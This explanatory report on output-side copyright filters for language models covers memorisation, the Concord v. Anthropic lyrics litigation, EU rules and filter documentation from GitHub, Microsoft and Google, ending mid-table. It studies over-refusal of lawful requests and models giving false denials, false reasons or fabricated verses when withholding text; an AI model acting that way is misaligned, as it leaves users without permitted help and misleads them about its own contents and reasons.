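# Output-side copyright filters and their effects on the honesty and helpfulness of language models

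## Why models repeat protected text, and what an honest refusal is

AI companies use output-side copyright filters to keep language models from reproducing text that belongs to someone else. A language model is a program that generates text after training on a very large body of writing, which for most commercial models includes protected text such as books, news articles and song lyrics still under copyright. Companies scan answers for copied passages and block them, train or instruct the model to decline certain requests, and cite the source when an answer matches a known text. These measures serve authors and publishers, but they also change what users learn from a model and can mislead them about what it has stored or why an answer stopped.

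A user asks a chatbot for the second verse of a song released a few years ago. This small, common request raises most of the difficulties. Whether the chatbot can supply the verse depends on what the model retained from training.

### How a model comes to store a passage

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system picks one of the likelier tokens, often with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) illustrates the task with a line from *A Tale of Two Cities*. After "it was the age of wisdom, it was the age of", many people can supply "foolishness". Some remember Dickens, and others expect an opposite of "wisdom". A model can reach the right word in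 either way, so a short match is weak evidence that it memorized the passage.

Training sets the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. At each position in a text, the training software compares the model's prediction with the token that comes next. It then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more likely. The weights are meant to capture general patterns of language, but the procedure doesn't limit how specific a pattern can be. A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, whom the U.S. Copyright Office cites, argue that when a learned pattern is specific enough, it is the training text. The Office's examples include a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* (1813) and one from a Lemony Snicket novel of 2000. The training step processes both in the same way because it takes no account of copyright.

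Memorisation is the storing of a training passage in the weights so that the model can, at least in principle, produce it again. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, describe it loosely as an unusually high probability for that particular passage. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it:

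P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a model gives every token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, it will produce the whole passage about 60% of the time. At 0.9 per token, it will do so about 0.5% of the time. One experiment that the Copyright Office cites used Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is hard to guess because it is grammatical but meaningless. Meta's Llama 3 model assigned "green" a probability of 20% after "Colorless", and assigned each later word more than 90%. Given the first word, the model would therefore produce the rest of the sentence more than one time in seven, which is very hard to explain without memorisation.

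Repetition in the training data is one of the main causes. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) found that the ordinary-language passages models recite after seeing many copies are largely web boilerplate, liturgy and software licences. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that larger models memorised more, and that longer prompts revealed more of what they had memorised. The words of a hit song appear on many lyric pages, so a large model is more likely to have memorised them than the words of an obscure album track. It has probably memorised the chorus better than the second verse, because the chorus recurs within each copy.

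Companies and rights holders disagree about how much memorisation matters. OpenAI told the Copyright Office that it is rare and "a bug, not a feature". Meta cited a study in which one model's memorisation rate was about one percent. The Office replied that even one percent may not be trivial, because the training set in that study held over 200 million documents.

Regurgitation is when a model outputs a memorised passage word for word or nearly so. Researchers usually call it extraction when they draw the passage out deliberately. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) distinguishes memorisation, which is a fact about the model's weights, from extraction, which is a fact about its output. A model can memorise a passage and almost never output it, so a chatbot's failure to recite a passage doesn't prove that the passage is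 absent from its weights. For Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper and colleagues found that 50-token passages from some books could count as memorised at probabilities as low as 10⁻²⁷, far too low for any user to see the passage by chance.

### Copies, paraphrases and the law

A verbatim copy has the same words in the same order. A near-verbatim copy drops, adds or changes a few of them. For example, Cooper reprints Llama 3.1 70B's version of a page from the first *Harry Potter* novel, and only scattered words differ from the book. A paraphrase expresses the same content in different words.

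Software usually looks for copies by comparing n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. A five-word run such as "two cups on the table", Cooper's example, could turn up in any novel. Researchers therefore treat a match as evidence of memorisation only if it is at least 50 tokens long, or roughly 37 words. Ordinary answers contain many shorter overlaps. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that, on average, 8–15% of chatbot text lay inside strings of 50 or more characters that also appear online. Some of those strings are rare memorised text, and others are stock phrases that anyone might write.

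The 37-word standard is scientific, and copyright law has no equivalent. In the United States, the right of reproduction covers parts of a work as well as the whole, including altered copies that remain substantially similar. A close paraphrase of a verse might therefore infringe while an exact quotation of one line might not. Anyone may copy public-domain text, because its copyright has expired or never existed. A text's status can differ by country, so the same poem may be free for one user to copy but protected for another.

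No length of quotation is guaranteed to be safe in the United States. Short quotations are usually protected by fair use, a US defence that permits some unlicensed copying, for instance in criticism, teaching or research. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Fair Use Index* lists four factors that courts weigh case by case: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the market for the original. Several of these count against a user who wants the second verse of a song, because a song is a creative work and one verse can be a large share of a short lyric. A critic who quotes the verse to discuss its rhymes has a stronger case than a site that offers it to people who want to sing along. Software that only compares strings cannot distinguish between these uses.

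Fair use also comes up in disputes over whether companies may train AI on protected text. Permission to train on a text would not settle whether a chatbot may reproduce it. In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ruled against the legal-search startup Ross Intelligence. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the ruling as the first US appellate decision on fair use in AI training, although the court stressed that Ross's product was not generative AI.

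### The path of a request

The user's question passes through several stages, and each measure acts at a particular one:

system prompt + user's message → model → output filter → reader

The system prompt is a set of instructions, usually hidden from the user, that the company places before the user's message. It can tell the model not to reproduce lyrics. Refusal training happens before anyone uses the model. It changes the weights so that the model tends to decline such requests even without an instruction. The output filter is separate software that checks the answer against an index of known text and then blocks, cuts or labels any matches. A citation can be added at this stage, or the model can write one itself if the system has given it search results. Some systems also screen the user's message before it reaches the model. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that none of these safeguards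 is infallible.

The order of the stages matters for honesty because the filter acts on text the model has already generated, and the result usually does not go back to the model. Suppose the filter cuts the verse after two lines and the user asks why the answer stopped. The model has at most the shortened answer to go on, so any explanation it gives is a guess unless the company passes along a record of the cut.

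The company's software, by contrast, often has the reason an answer stopped. A Google Cloud reference page lists a code named RECITATION among the reasons why generation can stop. The code goes to the developer's program, and what the user sees depends on how the developer handles it. *finishReason*, an undated post on Google's developer forum, describes an app in which answers broke off midway with this code and users saw only a generic error.

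### Six answers to one request

The request for the second verse can end in at least six ways. The sample wordings are invented.

| Answer | What the user gets | Does it mislead? | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | "I can't reproduce these lyrics because they are under copyright." | No, if copyright is the actual cause | Refusal training or the system prompt |
| False denial | "I don't know the words to that song." | Yes, if the model has memorised them | The model, perhaps through wording it learned in refusal training |
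| False reason | "A technical fault prevents me from showing the verse." | Yes, about the cause | The model's guess, or a message the company wrote |
| Silent truncation | Two lines of the verse, then nothing | Yes, if the user takes the fragment for the whole | The filter makes the cut; the company's design leaves out the notice |
| Fabricated substitute | Eight invented lines, presented as the verse | Yes | The model |
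| Summary with a link | A description of the verse and a link to a licensed lyrics page | No, if the description is accurate | The model, with search or links that the company provides |

The open refusal and the summary both withhold the verse, and neither is a lie. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) sets out the traditional definition, under which a person lies by making a statement they believe to be false with the intention that someone else believe it. Leaving something unsaid does not meet that definition. Some philosophers prefer a wider one, under which a person can also lie by withholding information with intent to deceive. An open refusal is not a lie even under the wider definition, because the user learns that something is missing and why.

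Silent truncation, in which a filter cuts off the output without notice, is harder to classify. It is not a lie under the traditional definition, because nobody has stated anything false. Yet a user who does not know the song may copy out two lines believing they are the full verse. It makes little sense to call the filter dishonest, since it compares strings and has no intentions. The company decides whether a notice appears, so it is fair to ask the company why one does not.

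True statements can mislead as well. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend that week. She truthfully answers that he has been ill for two weeks, but leaves out that she went on a date with him the night before. A chatbot that says it has no connection to a lyrics database could mislead in the same way. This may be accurate, but the user will probably conclude that the model does not have the lyrics.

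A company can also instruct a model to withhold the reason for a refusal. The Copyright Office cites a February 2024 blog post on the instructions that ChatGPT seems to have received for generating images. They restricted copyrighted characters and included the line "Do not discuss copyright policies in responses." A model can follow that instruction without saying anything false, but it can't give the most accurate explanation of a copyright refusal, so a user who presses for a reason is more likely to get a vague or wrong one.

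A model that fabricates a substitute may simply have continued the request with likely-sounding lines. Carson's *Lying, deception, and related concepts* distinguishes lying from what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which involves indifference to whether a statement is true. "Bullshit" describes an invented verse better than "lie" does, at least where the model has not stored the real one. Either way, the user may attribute the invented lines to the songwriter.

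### When a model is mistaken about itself

A false denial misleads the user whatever its cause, but calling it a lie also makes a claim about what the model believed. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) offer a workable definition. They treat a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood, and a lie as a statement that contradicts this belief and is made with the intent that someone accept it. They record evasive answers separately from lies and do not test for deception by omission.

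Their test concerns facts about the world, such as a country's poverty rate, whereas "I don't know the words to that song" is a statement about the model's own weights. It is far from clear that a model has reliable access to those. *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025) points out that a model without a sense of how much it has stored may recall too little or invent the rest. Asked for the song, such a model could deny knowing the words in one conversation and make up a verse in the next, without intending to deceive in either.

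Research on whether models have self-knowledge is mixed. According to the review in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), models can sometimes describe rules they learned in training but never saw stated, and models trained to predict their own behaviour do so better than other models do. Sceptics attribute some of this advantage to similarity between models rather than inner access. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) also cites earlier work in which the reasons a model gave for an output did not match the process that produced it. A model that gives a false reason may therefore be making an honest mistake, or something close to one.

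Refusals seem somewhat easier to predict than to explain. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) compared models' forecasts of their own refusals with what they then did. It used d′ to measure how well the forecasts separated refused requests from answered ones, with 0 meaning no separation. The models scored between 2.4 and 3.5 overall, which is good, but the score fell by 40–75% on borderline requests. The study dealt with harmful requests, so it is only suggestive for copyright, though a request to quote a few lines for a school essay is much the same kind of borderline case.

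A model may wrongly deny that it has memorised a verse, or cite copyright as its reason for withholding the words of an obscure song that it could never have recited. Even if the copyright claim is correct and the refusal follows company policy, the user is likely to infer that the model has the words. A model can also over-refuse, which means declining a permissible request. Aerni and colleagues had to filter refusals out of their data, including cases where a model declined to write a book review over copyright concerns. Over-refusal leaves the user without help even when every sentence of the refusal is sincere.

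Outsiders can check one of these mistakes more easily than the other. If a chatbot denies knowing a verse and later recites a long stretch of it that neither the user nor a search supplied, the recitation is good evidence that the denial was false. No comparable evidence can show that a model never had the words.

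## Court records and regulation on blocking protected text

Rights holders have asked courts to make AI companies keep protected text out of their models' answers, and the EU has included a similar commitment in a voluntary code. The most detailed record comes from *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit in which music publishers and Anthropic have argued since 2023 about how well the chatbot Claude withholds song lyrics and who is responsible when it doesn't.

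### The lyrics suit against Anthropic

Concord, Universal, ABKCO and several related companies sued Anthropic on 18 October 2023 in a federal court in Tennessee, listing 500 songs. A month later they asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that binds a defendant before trial. They wanted Anthropic to put "effective guardrails" on its current models so that Claude would not output their lyrics, and to stop using the lyrics to train future models. In this case "guardrails" covers refusal training, output filters and any other measure with the same purpose.

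In its opposition to the injunction, Anthropic (2024) told the court that it had always had guardrails, including limits on what the model can output, training that teaches the model to recognise and avoid infringing answers, and "other approaches". It called these measures "generally quite effective" but not perfect, and said that it had added more since the publishers sued. Anthropic publishes some of its instructions to Claude, but the description of the new measures is redacted in the public copy of the brief. One remaining sentence places them in "the model", which sounds more like training than a separate filter, but this is a guess because the surrounding lines are missing.

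In an example from the same brief, someone working for the publishers' expert asked Claude for the lyrics to "I Will Survive". Claude openly refused, saying it could not provide full lyrics "due to copyright restrictions", and Anthropic cited this as proof that its guardrails worked. Neither side had a reason in the dispute to ask whether the explanation was accurate or whether Claude had memorised the song.

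Anthropic had also offered to extend the guardrails to everything the publishers owned. By its account, the publishers replied that their catalogue changed constantly, then pointed to a public list of song titles without lyrics. A filter that compares strings needs the lyrics. With titles alone, a company could block requests that name a song, but it might then refuse someone who only wants to know who wrote the song.

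### The order of 2 January 2025

The Tennessee court decided it had no jurisdiction over Anthropic and sent the case to California. Judge Eumi Lee heard the renewed motion there in November 2024. Before she ruled, the two sides settled the part of the motion about existing guardrails, and she signed their agreement on 2 January 2025.

The *Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) between Concord Music Group and Anthropic requires Anthropic to maintain the existing guardrails on its current models and products, and to apply consistent guardrails to the input and output text of new ones. Anthropic may change the guardrails as long as this does not "materially diminish the efficacy of the Guardrails".

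The publishers also get a complaint procedure for as long as the case lasts. They can tell Anthropic in writing that its guardrails are failing to stop output that reproduces their lyrics "in whole or in part", or that creates derivative works from them. Anthropic must respond quickly and investigate. It must then explain in writing when and how it will fix the problem, or state clearly that it will not. The publishers can take the matter to the judge at any point. The procedure covers all the compositions they own or control, which they say number in the millions, not just the songs listed in the suit.

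The agreement sets no test for "efficacy", such as a maximum rate of leaks. If Anthropic relaxed its guardrails so that a critic could quote a verse in a review, it could argue that the quotation is fair use and that guardrails meant to prevent "infringing outputs" are therefore no less effective. The publishers could still send a notice, because the procedure has no exception for fair use. If Anthropic tightened the guardrails until Claude refused even to discuss the verse, the publishers would have nothing to complain about, and users have no procedure for complaining. The agreement also doesn't specify how Claude should explain a refusal, so Claude could give a false reason without breaching it.

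In March 2025, Lee denied the other half of the requested injunction, which concerned training. *AI copyright litigation recent legal developments* (Sookman, 2025) recounts that she objected to the "enormous and seemingly ever-expanding scope" of the works involved and found no proof of irreparable harm. Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters that her opinion did not address fair use. The notice procedure for outputs is about as broad as the request she denied, but Anthropic had agreed to it.

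### Guardrails as evidence

Both sides have since used the guardrails in their arguments about liability. In October 2025 Lee let the publishers pursue a claim of contributory infringement, which applies to a party that knowingly helps someone else infringe. The publishers had alleged that the guardrails let Anthropic analyse users' prompts and Claude's answers. Lee concluded that Anthropic could therefore plausibly have known of specific infringements, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*. A judge takes the allegations as true at that stage, so the ruling is not a finding about what Anthropic knew. But it suggests that software built to detect copying can also produce evidence against the company that runs it.

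The publishers later dropped that claim. Anthropic says they did so the night before it filed its main brief in April 2026. By then both sides were asking for summary judgment, a decision without a trial on points where no important fact is in dispute.

In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the publishers say that Claude produced verbatim or near-verbatim lyrics to all 499 songs now in the suit when their investigators asked for them, and also produced such lyrics in response to dozens of indirect requests. These results are good evidence that the guardrails let lyrics through, but they don't give a failure rate. Calculating one would require knowing how often Claude refused, and Anthropic complained in 2024 that the publishers had disclosed nothing further about their failed attempts.

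The two sides also disagree about when the guardrails began. The publishers call them an "after-the-fact" measure, whereas Anthropic says it has long used them and later strengthened them. If the publishers mean that there were no guardrails before the suit, the "I Will Survive" refusal is evidence against them, since Anthropic dates it to before the suit. But the publishers' 499 songs make it hard to accept Anthropic's early description of the guardrails as "generally quite effective". Each side chose evidence that helped its case, and the public record does not settle the question.

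Anthropic and the music publishers also dispute who makes the copy when Claude outputs a verse. Direct infringement requires "volitional conduct", meaning roughly that the defendant itself caused the copying. Anthropic argues that the person who writes the prompt is the infringer, and that many of the outputs came from prompts by the publishers' own agents, according to *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) from PayAuthors, a site that tracks copyright cases against AI companies. The publishers replied in August that the guardrails prove Anthropic controls what Claude outputs, as PayAuthors reports in *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026).

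Anthropic answered in September that a company which guards against lyric output cannot be training its model to produce lyrics. PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited expert analysis describing the current guardrails as "extremely effective". Even if they are, we can infer little from this about Claude in 2023. The description also omits how much the guardrails hinder users, since a guardrail that refused every question about music would be extremely effective at withholding lyrics.

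The publishers say that people use licensed sites to look up lyrics, identify a song from a remembered line and find translations, and that Claude has answered all of these kinds of queries with the publishers' lyrics. They count this as harm to their existing licensing market. But these are ordinary, useful requests, and a user who wants help understanding a foreign song may not consider the answer harmful, especially if the licensed site has no translation.

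Lee heard the motions on 21 October 2026. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that she seemed open to Anthropic's defence and suggested that AI-generated "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use. The publishers' lawyer said that Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics in six months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). Lee asked the publishers how Claude's ability to write lyrics threatened demand for their songs.

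At a second hearing on 30 October, she was less patient with Anthropic. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that she called the company's fair-use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue. Those categories also matter for filters, because an exact verse, a mash-up of two songs and a new song on the same theme could each have a different legal status. A guardrail that blocks all of them would probably block some lawful work. No ruling on the motions had been reported by early December 2026.

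The guardrail order applies only to the 2023 case, and publishers have brought other suits against Anthropic. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that on 4 November 2026 a California judge dismissed claims over lyrics from more than 20,000 songs but let the publishers amend their complaint. The music company BMG has also sued Anthropic.

### Books, news articles and German songs

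In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by book authors, filtering helped the company. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on the authors' books was fair use, although keeping a library of pirated copies was not. He noted that Anthropic used an output filter and that the authors did not allege any infringing copy had reached a user. If they had, he wrote, "this would be a different case". The Concord publishers quote that line to argue that theirs is such a case. Other companies could reasonably conclude from *Bartz* that a filter that lets no infringing copies through strengthens a fair-use defence.

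The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and attached 100 examples in which GPT-4 reproduced long stretches of its articles. OpenAI said the newspaper had made unusual efforts to produce them. In November 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations to show what ordinary users receive. The newspaper wanted them as evidence of copying, but a sample that large should also contain many refusals.

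The German music rights society GEMA won a ruling against OpenAI from the Munich Regional Court on 11 November 2025. The case concerned nine well-known German songs whose lyrics ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple requests. The court held that OpenAI, not the user, was responsible for those answers. It also held that lyrics memorised in a model's weights are copies under German law, even before anyone asks for them. An output filter can't cure that infringement, because the copies remain in the weights. OpenAI said it disagreed with the judgment, which was open to appeal.

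The Times and GEMA both complained about inaccurate output, but only as an injury to rights holders, not to readers who believed it. The Times said chatbots had credited it with articles it never published. GEMA argued that ChatGPT had wronged songwriters by attributing garbled lyrics to them, but the Munich court rejected that part of its claim.

### The EU code

Companies that provide general-purpose AI models in the EU can sign a code of practice, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories to its copyright chapter commit to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" that prevent their models from reproducing protected training content "in an infringing manner". They must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms of service or, for open-source models, warn users in the documentation. These commitments apply whether the company runs the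 model in its own product or supplies it to another firm.

The qualifying words leave room for lawful quotation, so a safeguard that blocks it goes further than the code requires. But the chapter's complaint mechanism is for rights holders, and users whose lawful requests are refused have no equivalent.

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes large video and social media platforms work with rights holders to keep infringing uploads offline, but it also states that this must not block lawful ones. It expressly protects quotation, criticism and parody. Legislators anticipated that filters would remove too much, so they let users challenge removals, a remedy that neither the code nor the Anthropic order provides.

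### Whether the law favours over-blocking

If a model reproduces a protected verse, the verse has an identifiable owner who may have a lawyer and a strong financial reason to complain. In the United States, a court can award up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringes, so the theoretical maximum for 499 songs is about $75 million. A wrongful refusal wastes a few minutes of one user's time, and the user may not realise that the request was lawful. Fair use gives nobody a right to have a chatbot supply the text. A cautious company therefore has good reason to block borderline requests. Microsoft's customers have a further reason to keep certain filters on, because its promise to cover copyright claims against them depends partly on their doing so.

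Technology users have some representation in court through the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), in which a civil-liberties group supports Anthropic in the Concord case. However, the brief mainly argues that generative AI serves the purposes of copyright and that the publishers' theory of market harm is wrong. Winning on those points would protect model training but would not make Claude more likely to quote a verse.

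Commercial competition pushes companies to block less, because a chatbot that refuses too much loses customers. The strength of this pressure probably depends on the request. Anthropic told the court in 2024 that typical users don't ask for existing lyrics. If that is true, refusing those requests drives away few customers. Refusing to help with editing, translation or literary criticism would drive away more, since people pay for that kind of help. Even then, dissatisfied users may have nowhere better to go, because rival companies face the same kind of lawsuits and their chatbots may refuse the same requests.

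On balance, the argument that models are under pressure to refuse lawful requests is convincing, but it can't show how many they actually refuse. Court filings are a poor source for that number because neither publishers nor AI companies gain much by counting these refusals.

Companies have a reason to let their models cite copyright openly when refusing, but to keep them vague about what text they have stored. An open copyright refusal is useful evidence that a company's guardrails work, and the company has no obvious legal reason to make its model give a false excuse. Admitting that the model has memorised the words is riskier, particularly in Germany, where the stored lyrics are themselves an infringement if the Munich ruling stands.

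## Product documentation on text matching and citation

Anthropic redacted most details about its guardrails from its public court filings. GitHub, Microsoft and Google disclose more about their filters, because outside programmers build products on their services and need to know what happens when an answer matches existing text. Their documentation describes where each filter looks for matches and what it does when it finds one, but includes much less about how often the filters are wrong.

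### How GitHub came to show its sources

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts software projects in file stores called repositories, many of them public. Its assistant Copilot suggests code as a programmer types. In 2021, a GitHub engineer measured how often Copilot repeated code from its training data while nearly 300 employees were trying out an early version.

The engineer collected 453,780 Python code suggestions from 396 "user weeks", each being one person's use of Copilot during one calendar week. Software compared every suggestion with the training code, ignoring spaces and line breaks and counting each name, bracket or punctuation mark as a word. It kept only overlaps of at least 60 words, or about six lines of code. Code the programmer had already typed counted towards the 60 if it was part of the same match.

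This left 473 suggestions, which the engineer sorted by hand. Removing near-duplicates reduced them to 185. Of these, 144 were too ordinary to call quotations: repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, and the usual ways of doing routine jobs. The engineer called the remaining 41 "recitations". They occurred about once every 10 user weeks (95% confidence interval: 7 to 13 weeks), or once every 11,000 suggestions.

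Each of the 41 recited passages had appeared in at least ten files of the training code, and 35 had appeared in more than a hundred. One was a standard software licence that appeared over 700,000 times. This fits the earlier finding that repetition drives memorisation. Copilot also recited code mostly near the start of a file, where it had little of the programmer's own code as context.

The engineer concluded that Copilot should flag suggestions that quote existing code because, unlike someone reciting a poem, a programmer who accepts a suggestion can't tell whether it is new. The argument concerns honesty as much as licensing, and it led GitHub to plan a feature that would show the source of a match.

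Only about 17% of the raw matches in the experiment were recitations, so a filter that blocked every match would mostly have removed routine code. This is the closest that any of the three companies' documentation comes to giving a false-alarm rate, although it comes from one programming language and an early version of Copilot.

### Copilot's filter today

*How GitHub Copilot handles data*, by GitHub vice-president Salva, describes the current process. The model's response goes to a GitHub server, where software removes the spaces and compares suggestions longer than about 150 characters with an index of public code on GitHub. Salva's *Establishing trust in using GitHub Copilot* gives the same threshold as 65 lexemes (the names and symbols that make up code), which is close to the 60 "words" in the experiment. GitHub says in its reference documentation that the comparison includes the code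 around a suggestion, so a short suggestion might match partly because of what the programmer wrote before it.

Users can choose to block or allow matches, unless their employer has chosen for them. If matches are blocked, Copilot discards any matching or nearly matching suggestion without showing it and tries the next one in the queue. Replacing a suggestion is less misleading than stopping a verse after two lines, because the replacement is complete and nobody presents it as a particular existing text. But a user who gets a worse suggestion as a result won't know why.

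If users allow matches, Copilot shows the matching code with a reference. In a code editor, Copilot logs the reference after the programmer accepts the suggestion, with links to the matching files and any licence that GitHub finds. In a chat, the reference comes at the end of the response.

Copilot's coding agent, which carries out longer tasks on its own, can't block matches. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) explains that even when a user has chosen to block them, the agent keeps the matching code and highlights it in its session log. Although GitHub is open about this, a colleague who reviews only the finished code could easily miss the reference and might assume the block had worked.

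GitHub says that less than 1% of suggestions match public code. In the 2021 experiment, the share was about 0.1%, including routine code and duplicates. GitHub almost never sees matches inside an existing application, but sees them far more often in an empty or nearly empty file. Someone who writes many short, self-contained programs, such as a student, will therefore probably encounter the filter more often than average.

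### What Microsoft counts as a match

Microsoft sells access to language models through its cloud platform, Azure, along with filters that customers can apply to the models' answers. One of these, protected-material detection, has separate checks for text and code. Both are on by default, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, and customers can turn them off.

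Microsoft publishes a guide to what the text check should accept and what it should flag. The limits differ by type of material:

| Material | Accepted | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Song lyrics | A relevant excerpt of up to 11 words that is not a substantial part of the song | More than 11 words, or a substantial part |
| News | Headlines, short excerpts, and brief summaries labelled as such | More than 200 characters that are identical or substantially similar |
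| Selected web content | Relevant excerpts under 200 characters | Longer excerpts, or longer passages that are substantially similar |
| Recipes | Ingredient lists and basic instructions | 40 or more characters of matching anecdote, creative naming or creative description |

"Selected web content" refers to one health website, webmd.com. Microsoft suggests using the check to catch book excerpts, although books have no category of their own.

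Two hundred characters is roughly 35 English words, close to the 37-word match that researchers treat as evidence of memorisation. The limit for lyrics is much stricter. Many song lines have fewer than 11 words, but two together often have more, so even a critic's short quotation could trigger the filter.

The guide also allows lyrics in the public domain and requires excerpts to be relevant to the user's question. The software probably cannot apply the relevance rule in every case, because developers who call the text check directly send only the text to be checked, without the question that prompted it. Microsoft's descriptions of the method also differ. *GA release of Protected Material Detection in Azure AI Content Safety* (Sherry_Shao, 2024) describes a search for matches in an index of third-party text, while Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a classification model,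 a program trained to sort text into categories. The guide may therefore be better evidence of what Microsoft wants the filter to do than of what it does.

In its guide, Microsoft accepts a refusal to provide protected text, but it also accepts changing the subject or "providing nonresponsive information". That makes sense for a copyright check, because none of these replies contains the protected text. A false denial would presumably pass for the same reason. Microsoft leaves other kinds of harm to other checks, so it isn't recommending evasion. But a company that judged its chatbot by this check alone would have no reason to prefer an open refusal to an evasive reply.

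### What the checks report

The text check works only in English and returns true or false, with no title, author or link. Sherry_Shao tells customers that "true" means Microsoft has identified the text as a "Copyright Violation". That overstates the result, because the customer might have a licence for the text, or the quotation might be lawful. An app that repeated this explanation could give its users a false reason for a missing answer.

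The code check is more informative. According to *Protected Material Detection for Code now in Preview* (kenarcher, 2024), it returns a link to a matching repository and the repository's licence. A match requires "a significant portion" of the code, with no figure given. The check also uses an old index, and Microsoft warns that it will not detect code added to GitHub after 6 April 2023, while GitHub refreshes Copilot's index every few months. Although GitHub made its code-referencing service available to Azure, a function published in 2025 could therefore produce a reference in Copilot but no match in Azure.

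Customers can run either check in filter mode, which blocks a match, or in annotate mode, which lets the answer through and attaches a record of the match. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* strongly recommends that apps display the source link whenever they display matching code. The app's developer decides whether to follow that advice.

### Checking an answer that the reader has already seen

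Most chatbots stream their answers, showing the words as the model generates them. By default, Azure holds back each chunk of text until the filter has checked it. If the filter blocks a chunk, the stream ends and the developer receives the code "content_filter". For an answer sent all at once, the developer normally receives that code and no text.

Customers who want faster streaming can choose asynchronous filtering, in which Azure sends the words immediately and checks them afterwards. Microsoft's *Content streaming* promises a warning within about 1,000 characters of the problem passage. That is around 180 words, longer than many verses. Its sample request is for the lyrics to "Hey Jude". The words reach the app one token at a time. A message then reports that the text is safe for the categories of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and the next reports protected text and ends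 the stream.

By that point, the reader may have several lines of the song on screen. Microsoft advises developers to remove or redact text in such cases, so a verse could appear and then vanish. This is probably more confusing than an ordinary refusal, especially if the app doesn't explain what happened.

If the filtering system is down or too slow, Azure sends the answer without checking it and gives the developer an error record. A reader who sees no warning can't tell whether the filter found nothing or didn't run.

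### The price of copyright cover

Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft promises to defend customers against certain claims over what the models generate. *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists the conditions for customers who configure their own Azure OpenAI service. They must include a system prompt that directs the model to avoid copyright infringement, and must test their product for copied third-party content. For open-ended writing or coding products, they must also keep two features turned on, the relevant protected-material check and a filter against attempts to bypass the model's safeguards.

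Microsoft's rules for copyright cover are stricter for text than for code. A writing app must run the text check in filter mode, so a customer who labels copied passages instead of blocking them loses the cover. A coding app can use either mode, but in annotate mode the customer must comply with any licence that the check cites. With asynchronous filtering, Microsoft won't cover text flagged after the reader has seen it, but it will cover code flagged late if the customer complies with the licence. GitHub's customers can likewise either block matches or follow the cited licences.

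The difference probably reflects how people license the two kinds of material. Programmers often publish code under terms that let others reuse it, but publishers rarely let the public copy a new song in exchange for attribution alone.

The conditions also make refusals harder to explain. A chatbot that meets them has both an instruction to avoid infringement and a filter that checks its output. When a verse is missing from a response, the user can't tell whether the instruction or the filter was responsible.

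### Google's recitation check

In Google's Gemini API, the code RECITATION marks an answer that stopped because of a match. Google has explained the code in several ways. The *Troubleshooting guide* says that the output "may resemble certain data", while an older Google Cloud page refers to "unauthorized citations". In *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, Halas quotes a third explanation, that the content "potentially contains copyright violations".

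These wordings would give a reader quite different explanations. The first is the safest because it makes no legal claim, but it is so vague that a reader would learn almost nothing. The troubleshooting guide doesn't say which data the output resembles or how long a match must be before the answer stops.

Google can also attach citation data to an answer, including the start and end of the matching passage, a title, a licence and a publication date. An app could use these to highlight the matching words and name their source, which Microsoft's text check doesn't allow. But Google says only that the citation field "may be populated", so developers can't assume it will be there.

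Google's *How Gemini Code Assist works* says that the assistant cites a source when it "directly quotes at length", but doesn't define "at length". Google's *Generative Code Assistance* says that if the same material is on several web pages, Google tries to cite "a popular source". Users are responsible for complying with the licence.

### One passage under three settings

Suppose a company builds a coding assistant on Azure. A reader asks it for a function that converts dates from one format to another, and the model generates 30 lines that match a file in a public repository. The file has the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse the code if they keep the copyright notice. In this invented example, the result depends on the filter's mode and on the app's design:

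| Setting | What the app's developer learns | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Block | That the filter stopped the answer, normally without receiving the text | Whatever the app's error message says, which may be nothing useful |
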